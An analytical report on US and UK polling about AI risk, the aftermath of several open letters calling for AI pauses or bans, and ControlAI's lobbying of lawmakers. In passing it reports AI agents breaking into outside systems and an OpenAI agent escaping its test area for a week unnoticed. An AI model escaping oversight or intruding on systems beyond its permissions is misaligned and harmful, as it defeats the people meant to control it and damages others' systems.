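The Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed 2,140 adults in the United States from 24 to 28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Polls taken months before the September warnings found similar shares, with 63% in February (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*) and 65% around the start of June (YouGov, 2026).

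The near-identical figures are hard to compare because 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, whereas almost everyone in the September poll gave a definite answer. Among those with an opinion, the share answering "too quickly" was about 75% in Pew's poll, 74% in YouGov's and 65% in the September one. The similar overall figures therefore don't show that the warnings changed nothing. The lower September share doesn't show that they calmed people either, since many who would have said they were unsure may have chosen "about right" instead.

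The party figures are also hard to compare across the surveys. Democrats and Republicans were 5 points apart in YouGov's survey, at 71% and 66%, and 22 points apart in the September one, at 76% and 54%. Part of that change could be real, because President Trump publicly opposed a slowdown that month, but the surveys differ too much for a firm conclusion.

Of the repeated questions above, only Quinnipiac's on harm in day-to-day life was asked nationally both before and after the September warnings. The result barely changed, from 55% in March to 53% after the warnings. Fear of extinction may still have risen, because people can worry about survival without expecting their own daily lives to get worse. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after the same week's warnings.

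About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they are saying, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Conservatives in Engagious's dial tests two months earlier responded less favorably to similar warnings. The Politico result is also surprising given Quinnipiac's finding that 74% have little or no trust in AI company leaders. Perhaps people who distrust these executives still take notice when they speak against their own commercial interest.

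### Worry without priority

The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

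These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and named AI. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else. The estimates are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but voters who expected AI to end humanity were apparently barely more likely than others to treat it as a priority, which is a serious problem for the salience route.

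A voter who can name only two issues might choose the cost of living and health care and still care about AI. Other voters may see no point in naming a danger that no candidate offers to deal with. Ron Theusch, a truck driver interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), mentioned the film *Terminator* but said he had no way to control where AI was heading. His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

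Asking whether an issue is important does not solve the problem either, because people can call everything important when they don't have to choose. In the September survey by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also rated the economy and the environment highly. Respondents did not see AI as either party's issue, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well, so a politician would have room to campaign on it.

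Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think voters treat the danger as theoretical until they see its effects in their own lives, and Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to change this. Opinion on a visible issue can change quickly. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between spring and summer 2026, with a 95% confidence interval for the rise of about 7 to 17 points. The share who expected AI's overall effect on the country to be negative did not rise over the same period (42% in spring and 39% in summer).

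That comparison is unusually reliable because the same 1,241 people answered both times, so a change in who took part can't explain the 12.5-point rise in their opposition to data centres. A data centre may affect a neighbourhood's electricity bills and water supply, and residents can ask a local council to refuse permission. They have no similar local way to oppose the risk of extinction. Irreplaceable's decision to start with electricity bills looks sensible on this evidence, although people who oppose a nearby data centre may not mind one being built elsewhere.

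The Argument's poll came before the September warnings, so voters may now give AI a higher priority. Repeating its two-issue question would be more informative for the campaigns than asking again whether people are concerned.

### Did immediate harms lose out?

When pollsters repeated their questions, concern about immediate harms mostly rose alongside concern about extinction, contrary to the distraction hypothesis. Between March and June 2025, the share of people who told YouGov they were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, while concern about extinction rose from 37% to 43%. Worries about dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by 5 points. In Pew's surveys, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs grew from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

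Answers to one YouGov question showed the opposite trend, with the share of American workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry falling from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Talk of extinction is not an obvious reason for the drop, since people became more worried about most other harms over the same period. Still, two worries that rise together may share a cause, such as the spread of AI products, and each might have risen further without the other.

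Polls can't show whether campaigners on bias or privacy lost money or publicity. In late 2023, an AI governance researcher looked for such losses in the months after the pause letter by checking new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and also looked for a parallel in environmentalism. The researcher disclosed being closer to the people focused on extinction than to their critics.

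Searches for extinction risk surged in spring 2023 and then fell back. Searches for "algorithmic bias" were 0.5 standard deviations higher after the surge than before it, and searches for "AI ethics" were 1.0 higher. But general interest in AI was also rising, which could have hidden any effect of extinction risk drawing attention away from other topics. The researcher therefore used a statistical model to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI as a whole. For most topics, the estimated effect of extinction searches was too close to zero to determine its direction. A rise of one standard deviation in those searches was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in interest in copyright, but a rise of 0.4 in interest in the linguist Emily Bender, a leading critic of extinction talk.

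The researcher treated copyright as the only harm that interest in extinction might have drawn searches away from. Yet the estimate for "AI ethics" was also slightly negative, at about −0.1, and its confidence interval excluded zero. Both results assume that nothing else affected searches for extinction and for the other topic at the same time, which the researcher conceded was not true. For instance, a court case about training data could lead people to search for copyright in a week when extinction was out of the news.

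Several prominent critics gained Twitter followers faster during the wave of extinction coverage, perhaps because reporters who covered the warnings also wanted someone to dispute them. If so, extinction talk brought the critics publicity, though they may have used it to argue about extinction rather than biased software.

Grants are more concrete evidence, because money spent on one cause can't go to another. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. It also raised its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. The MacArthur Foundation gave that institute $1 million for two years in 2021, but the researcher's list shows no renewal in 2023. Ten foundations announced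 in November 2023 that they would spend over $200 million on immediate harms, but they didn't give a deadline. Since foundations often take months to decide, some of these grants may reflect priorities from before the letter.

Government actions gave mixed evidence on whether existential risk was drawing attention away from immediate harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more distant dangers. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month, three of the four sessions on risks concerned subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle immediate harms. Critics could reasonably answer that space on a summit agenda is limited, and that this was the kind of attention they feared losing.

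Given this evidence, support for work on immediate harms is unlikely to have collapsed quickly. But the evidence covers less than a year and leaves out counts of newspaper stories, where one subject could most directly crowd out another. It also can't show how much support the critics would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction.

### Campaigns, products, incidents or insiders

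Each increase in worry since 2022 has several candidate causes, and they tend to arrive together.

| Period | What happened | What pollsters recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to summer 2023 | ChatGPT spread. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, the pause letter followed on 22 March and the Center for AI Safety's statement on 30 May. | Pew's measure of concern rose from 38% to 52%. |
| Summer 2023 to late 2024 | PauseAI and ControlAI started up and grew. | Concern about extinction fell to 36%, and Pew's measure stayed level. |
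| Spring 2025 | MIRI's book and the call for a superintelligence ban were still months away. | Concern about extinction rose from 37% to 43%. |
| Spring 2025 to spring 2026 | The book and the call for a ban appeared, and AI companies expanded their data centres. | Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm rose from 44% to 55%. |
| September 2026 | After reports of AI agents breaking into outside systems, a researcher resigned and company heads asked for a slowdown. | Polls found widespread fear for human survival, but expected harm in daily life stayed level. |

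The timing suggests that developments in AI and warnings from inside the industry affected public concern more than campaign groups did. Concern about extinction declined over a year and a half while the number of campaigners grew, then recovered before the two best-known campaign efforts of 2025. The September polls followed statements by an Anthropic employee and three company heads, who have a larger audience than any campaign group.

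The continuing rise in concern among young adults, too, is more likely due to worry about jobs than to campaigning, since they are the ones looking for their first job. In Pew's surveys, the share of people under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. In Gallup's, it rose from 62% to 75% in a single year. But these questions don't measure whether young people also heard campaigners voice their fears about work.

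The split between liberals and conservatives counts against any explanation in which one cause affected everyone alike. Conservatives could also see the better AI models, frightening incidents and campaign videos, but their concern about extinction stayed the same. Party loyalty may have determined how people interpreted the same news, since conservatives had a president who dismissed the danger and liberals had reason to distrust his allies in the industry.

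This evidence doesn't rule out an effect from the campaigns. The pause letter came eight days after GPT-4, and an annual survey can't separate the effects of two events that close together. Campaigners act when AI is in the news, so they will often appear to cause increases that would have happened anyway. Their effect can also be missed. If campaigners had spent three years explaining how an AI system might escape control, people would have been readier to see a break-in by an AI agent as a sign of worse to come. Pollsters would record a rise after the incident, and the earlier campaigning would get no credit.

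Warnings from company heads are partly connected to the campaigns. Altman and Amodei both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. Campaigners have spent years trying to persuade people in the industry to speak out, and they may have influenced the researcher who resigned or the executives who asked for a slowdown. These people could equally have drawn their conclusions from what they saw at work, and the dates of their statements are consistent with either explanation.

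National polls are also too imprecise to detect the effect of most individual campaigns. ControlAI's most successful paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views. If every view came from a different American adult who went from unconcerned to concerned, the concerned share of the country's roughly 265 million adults would rise by 0.6 points, well inside the margin of error of every poll in this section. Realistic effects would be much smaller. The pause letter and the extinction statement reached far more people through the news, but their effects are hard to isolate because YouGov's first reading came after the letter and there was no comparable group of Americans who had missed the coverage.

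Polling the same people every week would help separate the effect of an incident from that of a campaign launched a few weeks later. It would still not detect the effect of a campaign that persuaded only a few hundred lawmakers.

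## Open letters and what followed them

A case history can sometimes detect influence that polls miss. An investigator reconstructs who did what and when, then examines each step that campaigners take credit for. The claim of influence is strong if the responsible officials cited the letter, acted soon after it, and would probably have done something else without it. The last condition is the hardest to establish, but it matters most because officials often cite whatever supports a decision they have already made.

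Four texts published since 2023 have enough of a record to try to trace what followed them. They had a precursor in a January 2015 letter, in which Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts called for research on AI's effects on society.

| Text | Demand | Signatures | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI companies stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 1,100 on 29 March 2023, later 31,810 | No company paused |
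| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The world makes the risk of extinction from AI a priority | Hundreds at launch | Too general to judge |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | Governments agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 | Over 200 people and 70 organisations, later over 300 and 90 | No agreement |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody develops superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Over 50,000 soon after launch, later 134,015 | No government has enacted a ban |

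The Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell signed all four letters. The signatories overlap a good deal, so the letters don't represent four independent expert judgments.

### The pause that did not happen

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The letter calls for a six-month halt that is "public and verifiable" and includes every key developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies do not agree quickly. Companies and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. The letter also recommends government policies such as tracking large stocks of computing power, making companies liable for harm and paying for safety research. Governments could adopt any of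 these policies without a halt, which makes it easier to credit the letter with some success.

Press coverage focused on the famous signatories. Kahn (2023), reporting for Fortune, led with Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but also named two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. According to The Decoder, three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed. The exact number of signatories is uncertain. Someone shared the letter on social media before its release, and pranksters added false names. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives a total of over 50,000 within two months, far above the number the institute now shows.

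Bill Gates did not sign, saying that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Yudkowsky also did not sign, because he thought six months was far too little.

Six months later, Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, and that they had carried on because they were in a "race to the bottom". After a year, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, and the company did not announce GPT-5 until August 2025. Altman was correcting a claim in an earlier draft of the letter and gave no sign that the letter had changed OpenAI's plans, so the timing alone does not show that OpenAI partly complied.

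The letter did little to solve the collective action problem. It asked for verification but named nobody to carry it out, so a company that wanted to stop had no assurance that its rivals would stop too. Research on more successful demands suggests what else it lacked. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, analysed 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build, use or govern AI. The outcomes depended on whether the harm was tangible and easy to attribute, how visible the coalition was, what a concession would cost, who could enforce it, and how the challengers framed the problem. British students who got an exam-grading algorithm withdrawn could point to their own marks. The signatories of the pause letter had a very visible coalition, but the worst harm they warned of had not happened, and giving way would have cost the companies a great deal.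 (Pi and colleagues chose their cases for variety, so the study cannot show how often such demands succeed.)

### Why experts signed

The signatories of the pause letter were largely not people who feared extinction, though journalists and campaigners often treat them that way. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, studied the signatories' views for a course in the spring of 2023. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly all the early ones connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories.

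Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong, but expected the main signatories to attract public attention. Another contributor had not read the whole letter.

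They did share a belief that AI companies were moving too fast. Many worried about misinformation, fraud, job losses and the power of a few large firms. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called it bad engineering for companies to release products they did not understand. A few did fear human extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build it.

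These signatories signed mainly to send a message, though they differed over who should hear it. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". He believed the companies had slowed down, but admitted that nobody could know. The technology executive Alessandro Perilli doubted that anyone with a chance of building artificial general intelligence would let ethicists get in the way, and saw the letter as the only way to get so much attention from the press and regulators.

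The sample is small, and only about a quarter of the emails led to a contribution. People with reservations about the letter may have been more eager to explain themselves than people who simply agreed with it. The institute had also approached many early signatories personally, and those who signed later may have been more worried about extinction. Even so, the study gives reason not to treat the number of signatures as the number of people who hold the letter's views. The same applies to later texts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed the red lines call in 2025, but he explains in *AI red lines* that he could not fully endorse the call's claim that AI could "soon" far surpass human abilities.

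### One sentence and a summit

David Krueger, then at Cambridge, suggested a one-sentence statement because a shorter text leaves less to disagree with, and the Center for AI Safety published it on 30 May 2023. The statement was that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Gates and Altman, who had both criticized the pause letter, signed this statement. So did Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 100 professors of AI. Their signatures are much better evidence of concern about extinction than those on the pause letter, because the statement is only about that risk. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres publicly opposed the statement.

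Politicians took notice at once. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was looking at it "very carefully". The White House press secretary, asked about it, said the country had to reduce AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. The Elders, a group of retired leaders, cited it when they called for international cooperation on AI.

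The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park is the strongest case for the letters' influence because Prime Minister Sunak had publicly acknowledged the statement. He announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement appeared, and much of the agenda concerned the kind of danger the signatories had warned about. At the summit in November, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, promising to cooperate on safe AI development.

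It is harder to show that Sunak would have acted differently without the statement. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already drawn governments' attention to AI, and Sunak wanted Britain to lead in the field. He had also met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May, and the government's account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. They could have persuaded him directly, six days before they signed the statement. Britain might well have held an AI summit anyway. The statement more plausibly affected the summit's subject, since a prime minister who wants to discuss human extinction with foreign governments is less likely to be ridiculed once hundreds of experts have warned of it.

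The case that the letters led to the government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, is weaker. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce to which ministers gave £100 million in April 2023, a month after the pause letter but before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have caused it. The taskforce was also initially meant, in part, to build up British AI. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had signed the pause letter. This suggests that the government was willing to listen to people with such views, but it does not show that the letter got Hogarth the job or changed what he did in it. The United States announced its own institute during the Bletchley summit. By then each government could see what the other was doing, which was a reason to create an institute apart from any letter. The institutes also meet only part of the pause letter's call for independent auditing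 and powerful regulators, because they can test models but cannot stop their release.

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the pause letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk, then lists a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. Aguirre later added President Biden's executive order, the Bletchley Declaration and the European Parliament's approval of the AI law to the list. All of these came after the letter, but the European Commission had proposed the AI law in 2021, so the letter can only have influenced its contents. ChatGPT also gave legislators a reason to revise the law even without the letter.

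Citations of an open letter are limited evidence of its influence. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) reports that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, used the letter to press its members for faster progress on the AI ethics principles they had adopted in 2021. The letter may have helped by giving UNESCO a new argument, but UNESCO already had this aim. Similarly, Roussel and colleagues list expert statements, government actions and polls as signs that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous, but all three could have risen together because AI itself was improving.

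### Red lines at the United Nations

Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the call for red lines on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre that Russell founded at Berkeley. They urged governments to agree on limits that would be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

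*Global Call for AI Red Lines* leaves the limits open and offers only examples, such as forbidding AI to control nuclear launches, watch whole populations, pose as a human being or manipulate children. This made it easy for people who disagree about extinction to sign. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers among its signatories. Senior staff of competing companies signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton. So did the Chinese developer Z.ai and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The Chinese signatures would matter for any joint halt. But because the call left the limits open, governments could accept the principle and then quarrel over every example.

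Reporters were sympathetic but sceptical. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* said that turning words into action would be difficult, and Semafor wrote that such appeals increasingly felt like "experts screaming into the void". Within days, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later, Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quoted Trump as saying of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in".

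UN officials were more receptive. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked for such limits in September 2026, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). That month Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an international framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. In November, at a summit in Barbados, he urged governments to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Even if governments meet that schedule, they will finish well after the campaign's deadline, and a framework for managing risks need not prohibit anything.

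The UN had been moving in this direction before the call. A timeline in UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* begins with a warning from Guterres in 2017, followed by an advisory body's appeal for global governance in 2023 and a mandate from member states in 2024. Guterres recalled in a 2026 speech to the UN that only two other leaders had mentioned AI in the 2017 debate. The call may have supplied some vocabulary, but a separate dispute made "red lines" a familiar phrase in American politics, after the Pentagon asked Anthropic in early 2026 to drop its contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Nothing in this record shows that the call led any official to act differently.

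### A ban with bishops and a prince

A month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which demanded a ban on superintelligence. Its stated aim was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to build it. This makes sense given the game theory, but the knowledge has to reach the governments that would do the restraining, and a list of American and European celebrities is little evidence of what Beijing believes.

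The signatories were politically very mixed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It names no head of a leading AI company. Prince Harry came first in the headline of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety welcomed a "bipartisan coalition" for a moratorium.

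Yet the signatories did not all agree on what they had signed. The text calls for a "prohibition", but Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. How much this differs from a ban depends on how hard the demand is to meet, because a requirement that nobody knows how to satisfy works as a ban until someone finds a way to satisfy it.

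Governments did not take up the demand at first. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* observed that the major powers still regarded the AI race as essential to their security, and that Meta was using the word "superintelligence" to promote its models. In September 2026, eleven months after the statement, the British MP Alex Sobel and the American legislators Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced bills to prohibit superintelligence. These bills were closer to what the statement demanded than the Bletchley summit was to what any earlier letter demanded. But ControlAI had spent those months briefing lawmakers, and AI agents had been breaking into outside systems, so the statement is only one possible cause of the bills, which are also far easier to introduce than to pass.

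### Objections to the letters

AI ethics researchers complained that the letters overlooked immediate harms. Gebru and others said the pause letter amplified a "futuristic, dystopian sci-fi scenario" while AI was already hurting people. The Future of Life Institute replied that the two concerns are compatible and that it had supported measures against present harms, including the European AI law. The letter partly supports this reply. Its questions about propaganda and lost jobs come before the one about losing control of civilisation, and its first footnote cites a well-known paper on the dangers of language models that Gebru co-wrote. The objection fits the extinction statement better, since that single sentence mentions no immediate harm. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety answered that societies can manage several risks at once and that bias and misinformation are urgent too. The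 experiments and the funding records support him more than they support his critics. The red lines call went further towards meeting the objection. Its examples include surveillance and child abuse images, and its signatories include Kate Crawford, a scholar best known for her work on AI's present harms.

Other critics called the demands impractical. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismissed the pause letter as virtue signalling, and many people feared that a pause would let China catch up. The Future of Life Institute answered that computing power could be used to decide which systems to stop, and that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. The second answer doesn't apply to the superintelligence statement, which sets no end date. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a moratorium by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to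 China". It pointed out that the head of China's Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. The joint moratorium that Roussel and colleagues defend would answer this objection only if China agreed to join, and the statement includes no plan for securing that agreement.

The most personal charge is that company heads signed out of self-interest. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) recounts the views of critics who noted that these signatories could have paused their own work, some of whom suspected an attempt to interfere with regulation. The usual reply, that this is a collective action problem, explains why nobody paused alone. It does not explain why Altman criticised the letter calling for everyone to pause together, although a person can believe in the danger and still think a particular remedy is poor.

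In the case of the pause letter, the suspicion falls on Musk, Mostaque and Leahy. Musk founded xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, that same year, and the companies Mostaque and Leahy ran were well behind GPT-4. A halt to systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI while they kept working. That is a good reason to give their signatures little weight, but it has no bearing on the professors who signed, most of whom had no company to protect, or on whether a pause was a good idea.

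The extinction statement gives almost no evidence about its signers' motives, because signing it committed nobody to anything. An executive who was afraid of AI would have signed, and so would one who wanted investors to hear how powerful the product was or hoped for licensing rules that small rivals could not afford. The companies' later conduct is more informative. Aguirre, who is not neutral, wrote in 2024 that they were lobbying aggressively against regulation. If he is right, they did not simply want regulation, though they may have wanted some rules and fought others. Such lobbying also makes it harder to believe that fear of extinction guided their decisions. Amodei, Musk and Altman took a somewhat greater risk when they backed a slowdown in September 2026, since their companies would lose money if governments imposed one.

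## Campaigns aimed at lawmakers, voters, courts and companies

ControlAI asks individual lawmakers for meetings rather than relying on officials to notice an open letter. Its British campaign is the best documented of the campaigns of this kind about extinction risk. Nearly all the figures come from ControlAI or its allies, though Parliament's later actions offer a partial check on them.

### From a cold email to a signature

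ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began in the autumn of 2024. Its staff wrote to as many members as they could, offered each a briefing, and asked those they met to sign a public statement. They then encouraged supporters to speak out and propose legislation. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, all but 14 of them with the lawmakers themselves. About 42% were members of the House of Commons, 35% sat in the Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

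ControlAI kept the word "extinction" in the statement, although several MPs and staffers who saw an early version had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing it. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, because nobody wanted to go first. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and García Martínez describes growth from then on as "non-linear".

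By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters, 93 of whom sat at Westminster, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They report that 48.5% of the lawmakers who had not signed before a briefing did so afterwards. If all of the roughly 160 meetings they count were first briefings, about 78 people signed that way, and the other 47 or so signed without one. This fits the claim that support spread between colleagues.

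The published totals suggest that recruitment slowed. ControlAI passed 100 supporters in December 2025, about a year after it started, and took another five months to add 25. In late July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the number as "more than 125". The most willing lawmakers may all have signed by then, or the staff may have turned to drafting legislation.

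The conversion rate is also hard to interpret. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation, and news about AI was changing minds over the same months. García Martínez cites the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development as outside causes. Inviting lawmakers in random order would have helped separate these effects from the effect of the briefing.

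lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and place it at or near the top for speed. The ranking depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. About half of the 93 Westminster supporters are MPs, which works out at roughly three new MPs a month. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year, or about seven a month. It had a much easier start, though, since 61% of the public already wanted a referendum and Boris Johnson signed within ten days.

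### What a signature commits a lawmaker to

Supporters of the statement ask for very little on paper. They call on the government to regulate the most powerful AI by "delivering on its promise", so a Labour MP who signs is asking a Labour government to do what it had already said it would do. García Martínez explains that the aim was to raise awareness first and bring up a prohibition once lawmakers understood the problem.

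Some supporters want much more than the statement asks for. One supporter's LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. Others have different goals. Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would include "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities" as well as guardrails. A lawmaker can want both, but British investment in AI is an odd goal for a movement trying to end an AI race.

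What supporters did when ControlAI asked for more is better evidence than the signatures.

| What lawmakers did | How many | When |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the statement | 125, including 93 at Westminster | By 5 May 2026 |
| Sponsored an amendment creating a "kill switch" | 11 MPs | 18 March 2026 |
| Asked the prime minister to back a superintelligence ban | More than 70 MPs and peers | September 2026 |

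Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and a supporter of the statement, drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help and attached it to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened large-scale harm. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it could also give superintelligence its first legal definition, as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Existing AI might meet that definition sooner than its drafters intended. According to Ahmed, the OpenAI agent that escaped in July was outside its test area for a week before the company noticed, which seems to meet one of the three conditions, escaping human oversight.

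ControlAI also wrote the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which Sobel introduced in September. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence and would give the government powers to monitor AI development. It is a private member's bill, put forward by a backbencher rather than the government, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. The government rejected the idea almost at once, saying that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

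More than 70 lawmakers publicly asked for a ban, which is a good result for ControlAI. A large part of its Westminster support was probably willing to go further than the statement, even if some of these lawmakers had never signed it. ControlAI also clearly influenced the two legislative texts, since it wrote one and helped write the other. It is still unknown whether the briefings can change a vote.

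In the United States it is less clear who persuaded whom. ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, and Bernie Sanders appeared in a widely watched video with Jeffrey Ladish, whose nonprofit Palisade Research studies how AI might evade human control. On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and set up a cabinet-level agency to monitor leading models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and destroy any superintelligence that was built. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", according to Sanders's office.

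*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the ban's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describe AI already in use as having the traits they want to forbid. They could reply that this shows how urgent the matter is, but then they would be proposing to take existing products away from people, which it is harder to persuade voters to support than a ban on something nobody has built.

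### Videos, views and messages

ControlAI's staff talk to lawmakers about the risk of extinction, and the group tries to get constituents to do the same. It pays YouTube creators to explain the danger to their audiences, and its website has a tool for writing to representatives in about a minute. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, compared with about 8,000 for ControlAI's own channel. A separate episode of the science show SciShow, sponsored by ControlAI, drew 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

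View counts are a weak measure of persuasion. Hank Green, who runs SciShow and presented the sponsored episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes several positions on AI seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill everyone. If he came away unconvinced, many of his viewers presumably did too.

The number of people who wrote to their lawmakers is a more useful measure. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts 14 videos made with creators and more than 160,000 messages sent to lawmakers by some 30,000 people in Britain and the United States, or about five each. Even if all 30,000 had come from the two sponsored items with known audiences, fewer than one view in a hundred would have led someone to write. The true rate is lower, since some of them must have come from the other videos or ControlAI's mailing list. That might be a good return for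 online advertising, but ControlAI has not published what the videos cost.

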